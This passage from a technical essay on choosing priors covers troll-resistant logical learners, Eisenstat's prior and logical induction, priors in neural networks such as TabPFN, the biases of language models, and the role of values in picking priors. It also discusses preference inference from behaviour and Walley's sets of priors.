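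The troll does not have to search for suitable theorems. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* describes a troll that goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order and announces that x implies each of them. These announcements drive the probability of x to zero. Otherwise, the learner would have to assign positive probability to x and all the theorems being true together, which no computable prior of this kind can do. Predicting the announcements does not protect the learner, even if it has much more computing power than the troll. It is safe only if it proves the theorems first, in an order the troll does not influence.

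Demski is more concerned about learners that mislead themselves. A learner that searches for proofs has to choose the order of its search, and a bad order could have the same effect as a troll. Similarly, an agent's own stopping rule can change its estimate under Jeffreys's rule.

Endless swings can also cost the learner money. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski describes a bookmaker who bets on a sentence when the learner's probability for it is low, then charges the learner a fee to cancel the bet when the probability is high. If the probability keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.8, the bookmaker can repeatedly buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true for 20 cents and sell it back for 80. The probability can keep swinging even without a troll. Suppose the coin with two possible biases is actually fair, and the learner sees every toss. The learner's odds are 2 to the power of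 heads minus tails, and they will return to even infinitely often and then move away again.

### Eisenstat's prior

Eisenstat's solution, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, is to model the informant, as in the coin example. We choose a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The learner assumes that the informant draws each announcement at random from μ, and draws again if the sentence contradicts earlier announcements. The informant checks only for contradictions that follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so a computer can do the check in finite time.

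The probability of a sentence S is the chance that S appears somewhere in the infinite sequence of draws. When the learner hears a theorem, it conditions on that theorem being announced next, not just on the theorem being true.

As long as the announcements have not settled S, it could be the next draw. The chance of this is at least μ(S), so the probability of S cannot be lower. The negation of S could also be the next draw, with a chance of at least μ(not S), and S would then never appear. Therefore

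μ(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − μ(not S)

regardless of what the troll has announced.

The troll can still move the learner's beliefs within these limits. Suppose μ gives x and its negation a weight of 0.01 each. The troll announces that x implies each of a huge number of theorems, whose negations have a combined weight of 0.2. Drawing any of those negations would now refute x. If we ignore all other sentences, the chance that x appears before anything that refutes it falls from 1/2 to roughly 0.01/0.22, or 5%. More announcements could lower it further, but never below 1%, because the weights of all sentences add up to one.

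The learner's beliefs also converge. Suppose the announcements never settle a sentence S with μ(S) = 0.01. Some finite list of sentences includes S and leaves out a total weight of only 0.0001. If we keep drawing at random, the chance that S is settled before we draw a sentence outside the list is at least 0.01/0.0101, or 99%.

A finite list has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so the troll's announcements eventually stop ruling out new ones. After that, announcements can affect S only through sentences not on the list, and can change its probability by only about one percentage point. A long enough list makes this change as small as we like, so the probability of S converges. The limit depends on which sentences the troll announces, but not on their order. If the troll eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting beliefs are fully coherent.

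### What the protection costs

Because the weights add up to one, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For a sentence with a weight of one in a billion, the lower limit is practically zero, and a troll may be able to cause large swings in the sentence's probability before it settles. The designer decides which sentences get useful protection by choosing μ.

The prior also assumes that the informant chooses evidence at random, which is false if the informant is a troll. The limits still hold, because they follow from how the learner calculates, but they do not make its beliefs accurate. The learner never recognises a troll. Even after a thousand announcements that all count against x, it expects the next one to be a random draw from μ.

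In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski calls the prior "dumb" because it cannot infer hidden laws from examples. If there is a general law, the learner expects to hear it announced eventually.

Demski sketches an argument that letting the learner consider many kinds of informant cannot fix this in general. Suppose the learner trusts the informant and never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than one. Suppose it also gives some probability to an informant who will list every theorem of Peano arithmetic. After enough announcements, it could become more than 50% sure that it has met this informant. It would then have to give every theorem, including those not yet announced, a probability above 1/2, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. No computable learner can do that. The learner may be able to predict each announcement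 easily and still be unable to compute what the whole list implies.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries a more limited extension of Eisenstat's prior. The learner samples programs that accept or reject sentences within a time limit, and keeps those that fit the announcements so far. This should let it learn some patterns, but a program that has fitted every announcement may later reject both a sentence and its negation. The learner would then have to discard that program, so it may expect even a genuine pattern to stop eventually.

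### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues instead drop the requirement that a learner change its beliefs only by conditioning. They treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A learner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at the learner's prices while risking only a limited loss. They prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion for any computable process that supplies theorems, so the guarantee also covers a troll that a computer could simulate.

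A logical inductor's probabilities must converge, because a trader, like the bookmaker, could make unlimited profits from a price that kept swinging. The probabilities also become coherent in the limit, and the probability of an undecidable sentence does not converge to 0 or 1.

Unlike Eisenstat's prior, a logical inductor learns patterns. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7. It also does not need a separate prior over the informant's methods, because a trader could profit if the inductor kept misreading selected reports in a predictable way.

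However, Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it uses computing power inefficiently and its guarantees apply only in the long run. It would still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, so the guarantee does not limit how far a troll can move its beliefs before an agent has to act on them. Eisenstat's limits apply from the first announcement, but they are useful for only a few sentences.

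## Priors in neural networks

Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, and usually nobody writes down a prior for them. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes to reduce errors on examples. The network still favours some hypotheses over others before it receives the data at hand, because of its architecture (how it combines its weights), its training method (including how the starting weights are chosen) and its training data. In one network, TabPFN, the prior is a program that its developers have described in detail. For most others, researchers have to infer the prior from the network's behaviour. Jeffreys's rule fails for such models, and attempts to adapt the other statistical rules have needed extra choices.

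### A prior in the form of a data generator

TabPFN predicts a missing column of a table from the other columns. For example, it can predict whether each patient has a disease from their test results. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones. They accurately call the program that generates the tables "our prior".

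Suppose a generator picks a coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses the coin eleven times and hides the last toss. A network forecasts the hidden toss and is scored by logarithmic loss. Of the generated sequences that begin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, two thirds continue with a head, so the network's average loss is lowest if it forecasts 2/3, which is the Bayesian answer under a uniform prior. If the generator drew the chance of heads from Jeffreys's prior instead, the best forecast would be 0.682. The network never applies Bayes' theorem, but training moves its forecasts towards those of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution the generator draws from.

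TabPFN's generator makes each table in five steps:

1. It draws general properties, such as the number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a causal graph, adding nodes in a way that favours links to nodes that already have many.
3. It gives each link a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories, and adds noise.
4. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the nodes that have no causes and calculates the effects through the rest of the graph.
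5. It picks some nodes as the visible columns and another as the column to predict, then distorts, rounds or removes some of the values.

The second step favours simple causal structures, because the logarithm of the number of nodes is uniformly distributed. If the number could range from 2 to 128, about half of the graphs would have 16 nodes or fewer, compared with 12% if every number were equally likely. The same logarithmic spacing partly solved the cube factory problem. Here too it needs limits, which the designers set. Hollmann and colleagues say they chose the generator's settings to cover "scenarios that we expect to encounter in real-world tabular data", so TabPFN's prior is subjective in the statisticians' sense.

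Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They scored methods on a scale from 0 for the worst on each dataset to 1 for the best. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752. Tuning CatBoost for up to four hours raised its average to 0.822, while TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per dataset. With half of the training rows, TabPFN still matched CatBoost's default performance.

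### Data unlike the generator's

A Bayesian forecast is only as good as its prior, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that TabPFN's forecasts are optimal and well calibrated only for tasks that the generator covers adequately. Real data have often met this condition. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on five real datasets in which the network's 95% intervals contained the true value 95.2% of the time on average.

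Zhang and colleagues also generated data in which the outcome was a linear function of up to 100 variables. When at most 10 of the variables mattered, TabPFN tended to predict better than LASSO, a standard method designed for such cases. When all 100 mattered equally, it did much worse than ordinary least squares, a simpler method, and more data did not help. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's generator rarely produces such tables, but they could not check because the training tables are proprietary.

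More data would help an exact Bayesian learner with the same prior. If the generator produced such tables once in ten billion times, overcoming the low prior probability would take about 33 bits of evidence, which a large table can easily supply. But a table that rare would probably not appear even once among 100 million training examples, so training would not have corrected the network's answers to it. TabPFN can therefore fail on data that has a small but positive probability under its prior. Computable approximations of the universal prior have a similar weakness.

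Simple tests can reveal other gaps. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) found no sign that the first version of TabPFN could detect periodic patterns. As the data showed more cycles, its predictions moved towards 50%. Repeating the same column up to 64 times made its predictions more confident, although the copies added no information. Someone who prepares the table could exploit this, much as duplicate variables can distort a comparison of models. Yet when the network classified 57 tissue samples from 22,283 gene measurements each, a task far outside its intended range, it nearly matched logistic regression and beat two other standard methods.

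The designers have responded to failures by changing the prior. *Beyond IID* (June 2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets. TabPFN and similar networks led on small tables whose rows were interchangeable. Older methods led on very large tables and on grouped data, where the task might be to make predictions for a hospital not in the training data. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) described a new version from Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN. Its generator produces more realistic grouped data, more tables with many columns and more variables with many categories. The new version came first overall on the June benchmark, although conventional networks tuned for each dataset still led on grouped data, very large tables and forecasts of later events. Prior Labs also doubled the network's width, so we do not know how much of the improvement came from the prior.

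Choosing a prior by its results on many earlier datasets is reasonable if future datasets will resemble them, but it is quite different from starting in ignorance. Designers can also train the network directly on real data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that additional training on real tables improved that version further. Users have to trust the designers' choices. A company selling a similar network for drug trials could make treatments look weaker by generating few training tables in which a treatment works, and its customers would find out only by testing the network on cases with known answers.

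### The preference for simple functions

Most networks have no generator, but we can still measure a prior by setting a network's weights at random and recording which function it computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this 100 million times for ten-layer networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each function had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so there were 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

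A function's complexity K was measured by writing its 128 outputs as a string and estimating how far the string could be compressed. When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Jeffreys similarly divided probability among regression models by giving each number of variables the same share.

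When the standard deviation was 8, the preference for simplicity was weaker. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that together they had nearly all the probability.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. A learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data perfectly does no better than chance on the other inputs, for the same reason that equal probabilities for all patterns of ravens prevent learning. When the true function was simple, networks that started with the smaller weights made far fewer errors than those with the larger ones, but both did badly when it was very complex. Averaged over all possible functions, no learner does better than any other, so the preference for simplicity helps only because the functions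 we want to learn tend to be simple.

These measured preferences can reasonably be called a prior because they predict the results of training. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions the trained networks computed. Larger starting weights also led to worse predictions on two standard image datasets, although those networks were too big for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from other preferences, beyond simplicity, that arise during training.

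Whether a function counts as simple depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. If we list the inputs in numerical order, a function that copies its first input bit outputs 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is a very simple string. If a fixed random table scrambled the 128 inputs before they reached the network, the same rule would look like a patternless string and have a tiny prior probability. The encoding therefore has the same role as the reference machine in the universal prior. The type of unit also matters. The standard deviation of the starting weights had a large effect in networks with the smooth function tanh, but hardly any in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

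### Why Jeffreys's rule breaks down

Jeffreys's rule does not depend on how we parameterise a model, which can help avoid arbitrary choices. However, it assumes that different parameter values give different distributions for the data, which is false for neural networks.

The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its prediction is abx. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 6. If the errors are normal with variance 1, the Fisher information matrix is the average of x² multiplied by

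| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. For a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx for input x, with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this determinant is proportional to a²b² − (ab)², which is always zero. The density is therefore zero everywhere, so the rule gives no prior. The same thing happens in any network of ReLUs, because doubling all the weights into a hidden unit, including its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged.

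In the small example, we could fix this by treating the product c = ab as the only parameter, and Jeffreys's rule would then give a uniform prior for c. Larger networks have no such simple fix because some functions have more redundant parameters than others. Suppose the prediction is a × tanh(bx). Both weights usually matter, but if either is zero, the prediction is always zero and the other weight has no effect. The determinant is positive for most weights and falls to zero along the lines a = 0 and b = 0. Jeffreys's rule therefore gives the least density to the weights that produce the simplest function.

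By contrast, an ordinary prior on the weights favors simple functions, because many combinations of weights produce them. If a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their product c = ab is within 0.01 of zero with probability 5.6%, compared with 1% if c itself is uniform between −1 and 1. This effect may be one reason why Mingard and colleagues found a strong preference for simplicity.

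### Adapting the statistical rules

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models that have this kind of redundancy. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use it to extend minimum description length to neural networks. They define a two-part code in which a hypothesis gets a short codeword if a large volume of weights produces nearly the same distribution. For n observations from a distribution that the network can represent, the excess code length compared with the true distribution's code is

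λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of suitable weights shrinks as we demand a closer match, and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. In a regular model with k parameters, λ is k/2 and m is 1, which gives the familiar (k/2) log n. In the example with prediction abx, if the true function is zero, λ is only 1/2 and m is 2, even though there are two weights. For a million observations, the leading term is about 10 bits, whereas the formula for regular models would give 20.

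Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with larger estimates of the learning coefficient λ tended to be harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that λ measures something real about a network's complexity, although nobody knows its true value for such large models. But it does not provide a neutral prior, because the code favours functions that are, in the paper's words, "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias", and changing the architecture changes which functions are simple.

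Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2022) had already tried to use reference priors in *Deep Reference Priors*. The prior that maximises the information expected from a finite sample is typically discrete, so they represented it by a collection of complete networks. They trained these on unlabelled images so that each network made confident predictions but different networks disagreed, then used labelled images to determine which networks to trust. With five labelled images for each of ten categories, the method classified 85.45% of test images correctly, which was competitive with the best methods at the time.

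This was an impressive result for an objective prior, but Gao and colleagues chose the number of networks themselves and adjusted a constant that the theory sets to 1. Their prior also changes with the sample size, as other reference priors for finite data do.

They also studied a learner that trains on one task before moving to another. Their formula gives less prior weight to networks that fit the first task's data well, so that the second task's data has as much influence as possible. Applied strictly, this cancels everything learned from the first task, though they also describe a softer version. Engineers who pretrain a network usually want the opposite, because they hope that what it has learned will carry over.

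### Pretraining on human text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text from what comes before it, using an enormous amount of text written mostly by people. This pretraining gives the model expectations about almost any subject, which act as a prior when a user puts data in the prompt. These expectations come from the people who wrote the text and the developers who selected it, so there is little reason to think they are neutral.

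*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) prompted language models to flip a coin, using 50 different wordings, and every model was biased towards heads. Larger models in the Pythia family had much the same bias as smaller ones. Stating the coin's chance of heads in the prompt did not fully remove the bias, even in models trained to follow instructions. The principle of indifference gives heads and tails equal probability, but the models had learned from text, in which people presumably mention heads more often.

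A model's answer before it sees any data reveals only part of its prior. Suppose a model outputs "heads" 70% of the time. Its prior for the coin might be Beta(0.7, 0.3) or Beta(70, 30), since both have a mean of 0.7. After ten tails in a row, the first prior gives the next head a probability of 6%, while the second still gives it 64%. To tell them apart, we have to show the model some data and see how much its answers change.

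A language model may not have a single prior to measure. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked nine models from three families for the probabilities of different choices of travel, restaurants and products. Its results cast doubt on the common assumption that researchers can extract one fixed prior from any language model. But *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) inferred the prior that would best explain a model's answers, and found stable results on a standard test for social stereotypes. The two findings are compatible, since a model could have stable expectations about one set of questions and still give different probabilities in another context.

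A model's prior can also affect its answers on tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting or forming acronyms. Zhang, Veselovsky and McCoy (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, found that models sometimes got these tasks wrong because they favoured text that was more probable in general. Telling a model not to rely on its prior knowledge greatly improved its answers, and further training removed the correlation between its errors and the prior. This sensitivity to instructions is useful, but it also means that anyone who can add text to the prompt may be able to change how much the model relies on its prior.

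## Values in the choice of prior

All the default rules described so far leave something for a person to decide. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether such decisions can be free of ethical and social values. They have mostly considered questions of fact, where a learner can keep its probabilities at least partly separate from anyone's interests. The learner cannot do this when the unknown is what a person wants, because the person's behaviour fits their actual goals and the exact opposite of those goals equally well.

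### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, and is therefore partly ethical. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, give the example that we should want stronger evidence that every parachute in a batch will open than that customers will like a new shampoo bottle.

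Suppose wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs A and wrongly rejecting it costs B. If the hypothesis has probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of pB. Accepting is therefore better when

p > A / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad, it is 99%.

Rudner argued against the ideal of value-free science. *Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022) defines this ideal as the view that scientists should avoid ethical and social value judgements, as far as possible, in genuinely scientific decisions such as assessing a hypothesis. Values may still influence which questions scientists study and what society does with the answers. Rudner claimed that even a perfect scientist could not meet the ideal, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the scientific method.

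The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not the Harold Jeffreys of Jeffreys's rule) denied this. He replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report p and leave A and B to whoever has to act, so one report can serve people with different thresholds. A pump with a 3% chance of failing may be good enough for a garden fountain but not for a hospital.

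### Choosing the probabilities

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. This argument is not convincing for an ideal Bayesian, who has a degree of belief and updates it. But Parker and Winsberg find it plausible for real people, who can be unsure what probability their evidence supports.

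The philosopher Daniel Steel took the argument further in 2015. According to Parker and Winsberg, he pointed out that scientists often lack the exact degrees of belief that Bayes' theorem requires. They have to choose a uniform, normal or other distribution to represent what they think, and the choice can depend on which mistakes would be worse.

Suppose ten pumps have each run for a year without failing, and an operator will install an eleventh if its probability of failing within a year is below 5%. That probability is 4.5% under Jeffreys's prior, so the operator would install the pump, but 8.3% under the uniform prior, which would rule it out. An engineer with no other reason to prefer either prior might choose the uniform one because a failure would do more harm than an unnecessary delay.

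A good objection to choosing a prior this way is that the operator presumably already accounted for the harm of failures by setting the threshold at 5%. If the engineer also chooses the prior with that harm in mind, the harm counts twice, and the operator may never find out. Reporting both probabilities would be more honest, but an automatic system that has to install or reject the pump still needs either a single probability or a rule for acting on two.

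### Models built for a purpose

Parker and Winsberg argue that values can affect probabilities even if nobody thinks about the consequences of error. Ideally, a scientist would condition on everything she knows. For a complex system this is impossible, so she replaces part of her knowledge with a simplified computer model. The model's builders decide which simplifications to accept based on which results they most want to get right, and their reasons for these priorities are often social. With other priorities they would have built a somewhat different model, and the same knowledge and data would have led to different probabilities.

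The UK's 2009 climate projections are one example. The researchers put priors on the uncertain parameters of a climate model and updated them according to how well the model reproduced past data. They then used the updated probabilities to weight the model's projections. They also allowed for the model's remaining errors, but estimated these partly from the differences between other climate models, which have their own simplifications.

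This influence does not push the answer in any particular direction. If a German weather agency prioritizes accurate predictions of rainfall in Germany, that does not make its model more likely to predict rain in Hamburg. Parker and Winsberg therefore do not consider this influence wishful thinking, but they think it can be unfair. If some African countries had only global forecasts from Europe and North America, and the forecasters gave little priority to African rainfall, people in those countries would get less reliable warnings of floods and droughts.

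Parker and Winsberg argue that even a careful Bayesian often cannot correct for the simplifications in practice, because teams build such models in layers over many years, and later parts may compensate for errors in earlier ones in ways that nobody fully understands. Agreement between several models does not solve the problem either, since their builders may have had similar priorities and made the same simplifications.

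The choice of a default prior also depends on the user's goals. The reference prior for one quantity can give bad estimates of another. Berger and colleagues let the user's preference for sparse models help decide among priors for variable selection.

### The case for value-free inference

A defender of the ideal can accept much of this. The ideal permits values in the choice of questions, and deciding what a model should predict accurately looks like part of that choice. It also permits epistemic values, which Steel defines in *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* as those that promote the attainment of truths. Preferring a prior because its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time reflects an epistemic value, but preferring one because it makes a company's drug look safe does not. Steel accepts the argument from inductive risk, but the distinction between epistemic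 and other values is useful to both sides because it shows that a choice can involve judgement without involving ethics or politics.

Dressel gives two reasons for wanting to keep other values out. First, people rely on science to make their own decisions, and if scientists' ethical views shape the findings, they limit people's autonomy without their consent. Second, wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is.

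Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, add that the argument from inductive risk shows only that scientists can be wrong, which defenders of the value-free ideal never denied. A threshold for statistical significance helps scientists decide whether data show a real effect, but before accepting a theory they also look for other sources of error and try to eliminate rival explanations. Scientists who disagree about evidence can judge each other's standards by their shared aim of finding the truth. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc see no comparable way to settle disagreements about social values, so they expect that bringing such values into inference would usually make conclusions less justified.

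Dressel takes a position in between. He concludes that nothing forces an ideal Bayesian scientist to make ethical judgements in a way that refutes the ideal, but that she should make them in some cases.

A choice of prior is easier to defend when people agree on a test of accuracy. Two designers can compare priors for a coin by simulating how often the intervals miss the coin's true bias, without asking who benefits. The choice is harder to defend when tests conflict, as they do for normally distributed payoffs, where the reference prior gives exact intervals but a flat prior is safer for a bandit agent. Choosing between them means deciding how much accurate reports matter compared with avoiding a rare disaster.

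The appeal to the choice of questions also fails when people use a model for questions its builders did not have in mind. Parker and Winsberg point out that this happens with weather and climate models, which are too expensive to build separately for each question. The values behind a model's original purpose therefore affect its answers to other questions too. Likewise, when an agent uses one prior for many tasks, the values behind the choice of that prior affect all of them.

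### Inferring what a person wants

In the examples so far, a fact such as whether a pump fails could eventually correct a bad prior. A learner that tries to infer a person's goals from behaviour may never get such a correction.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A reward function gives each situation and action a number. A machine that knows what a person is trying to do could help them do it better, rather than just imitating them and copying their mistakes.

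The most widely used version is based on maximum entropy, and Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008. In the simplest case, the designer lists some features of each possible course of action, such as the length and cost of a route. The learner then finds the distribution over courses of action that has the greatest entropy among those whose average features match the person's. As with the loaded die, the solution has an exponential form:

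P(course of action) = exp(R) / Z

The method treats R, a weighted sum of the features, as the reward. This assumes that the person is noisily rational, meaning they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones.

Suppose a commuter takes a long route on 80% of days and a short one on 20%. The method infers that the long route's reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This inference is reasonable if the commuter enjoys the view on the long route, but mistaken if the commuter wrongly believes that the short route is usually closed. In the second case, watching for another year will make the learner more confident in the mistaken inference.

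The method also makes an assumption about how rational the commuter is. We can write the exponent as βR, where β measures how reliably the commuter chooses the better option. The choices determine only the product of β and R, so a reward difference of 1.39 with β = 1 fits the data exactly as well as 0.139 with β = 10 or −1.39 with β = −1. In the last case, the commuter prefers the short route but tends to pick the worse option. Nearly everyone would dismiss that explanation because of what they already believe about people, since the choices fit all three equally well.

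### Why simplicity does not separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple hypotheses does not exclude such perverse explanations. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and so includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if applying p to R gives exactly what the person does. Whatever the person does, every reward function is part of some compatible pair.

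Suppose a man plays chess fairly well but loses to a stronger opponent. The obvious explanation is that he wants to win and sometimes overlooks threats. Three degenerate explanations predict the same moves:

| Planner | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | To make exactly the moves he makes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perverse | To avoid exactly those moves | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
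| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes those moves whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as the universal prior does. Any compatible pair must contain roughly as much information as the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces that behaviour. The degenerate pairs contain hardly any more. If, for illustration, the shortest program for the man's behaviour were a million bits long, each of them might need another 100 bits. The obvious explanation also has to specify which threats he overlooks and when. If that took 1,000 extra bits, its prior weight would be smaller than theirs by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰.

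They conjecture, but do not prove, that reasonable explanations are longer. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. A reasonable explanation of someone's behaviour therefore contains information about both the person and whoever is judging it.

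Their other result does not need the conjecture. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the reasonable explanation and add an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs again. Under this new explanation, the man wants to lose but plans so badly that he makes the same moves as before. The two explanations are almost the same length. They also predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however many games the learner watches.

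A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an agent that knows nothing about the person's rationality. Whatever the agent does, there is a reward function under which its loss, compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest loss possible.

The results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take few bits. A designer could instead pick a reference machine that favours the sensible explanation, but this choice would build a judgement about human goals into the prior.

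Asking the man what he wants would still require assumptions, because speaking is also behaviour. A player who wants to lose and always says the opposite of what he wants would also say "I want to win". To treat his answer as evidence, the learner has to assume that people are usually honest and know their own minds.

Studying his brain might help more, since the theorem covers only behaviour. A brain may contain signals that represent winning as good, which would be evidence against the indifferent planner. Somebody would still have to decide which signals represent what he wants, and that is the question in dispute for a smoker who is trying to quit.

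Armstrong and Mindermann also consider treating apparent biases as good decisions by a mind with limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved. They object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would confuse people's goals with evolution's. They are more hopeful about starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit a person's systematic errors, but this works only because it assumes from the start that the person is close to rational.

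"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which behaviour cannot supply. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. Quite weak ones may be enough to rule out the hypothesis that a chess player wants to lose. Cases where people disagree are harder. If someone often shops online late at night and regrets it in the morning, a shop's designer might count the purchases as preferences and the regret as a passing mood, while a debt adviser might do the opposite. Each could build a learner that fits all the data, but the two learners would act on different accounts of what the customer wants.

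### Carrying a set of priors

A learner that cannot justify a single prior could keep a whole set, update each one and report the range of the answers. The best-known example comes from the statistician Peter Walley. For a coin, the set contains every prior Beta(st, s(1 − t)) with t between 0 and 1. Here t is the prior's mean, and s is its strength, measured in imaginary tosses. After n heads in N tosses, the probability of another head under one of these priors is (n + st)/(N + s). Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the interval

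n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s)

After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the interval for the probability of heads is 0.636 to 0.727 for s = 1 and 0.583 to 0.750 for s = 2. The first interval contains the estimate from Jeffreys's prior, and the second contains the one from the uniform prior. Before any tosses, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which expresses ignorance better than any single probability.

Walley's method can also resist manipulation by relabelling. With several categories, the interval for each has the same form and does not depend on the number of categories. In the earlier example with three observations, the category that occurred twice gets an interval of 0.50 to 0.75 for s = 1, whether the designer lists a thousand categories or a million.

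Somebody still has to choose s. If none of N pumps has failed, the upper limit on the probability of failure is s/(N + s). To bring this limit below 5%, the operator needs 20 successful pumps if s = 1 and 39 if s = 2. The data cannot determine s, because s sets how quickly the learner should narrow the interval as data arrive. An operator who fears failures has a reason to choose a larger s, which is more cautious.

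An interval also does not determine what to do. Suppose installing a pump is worth 0.05 − p to the operator, where p is its probability of failing, and rejecting it is worth nothing. After ten successful pumps, common decision rules give different advice:

| Decision rule | s = 1 (0 to 9.1%) | s = 2 (0 to 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each action by its worst case | Reject | Reject |
| Judge each action by its best case | Install | Install |
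| Minimise the largest possible loss compared with the better action | Install | Reject |
| Act only if all the priors agree | No decision | No decision |

The rule matters even more for an agent that has to explore. An untried option's probability of success could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so an agent that judges by the worst case will never try it if another option is known to succeed sometimes, while an agent that judges by the best case will. If the known option succeeds 45% of the time and the new one always fails, the best-case agent gives up on the new one after two failures for s = 1, three for s = 2 and thirteen for s = 10. A designer who prefers caution to discovery will want a different rule, and possibly a different s, from one who prefers discovery.

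Errors in observation create a further difficulty. Suppose a sensor misreports 1% of tosses. A coin that never lands heads could then produce any record, though a long run of reported heads would be very improbable. Walley's set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the coin never lands heads, and others arbitrarily close to certainty that it always does. For any finite record, some of these priors are extreme enough to outweigh it, so the interval stays at 0 to 1 however many tosses the learner sees. The designer can fix this by keeping t away from 0 and 1, but then has to decide how far.

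Scientists sometimes use a fixed list of ranges instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is above 66%. Parker and Winsberg think this makes conclusions less sensitive to the values behind a model, because small changes in the model's results often leave the conclusion in the same range. But Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Parker and Winsberg report her argument that scientists whose beliefs match none of the permitted options have to make a value judgement about which one to report.

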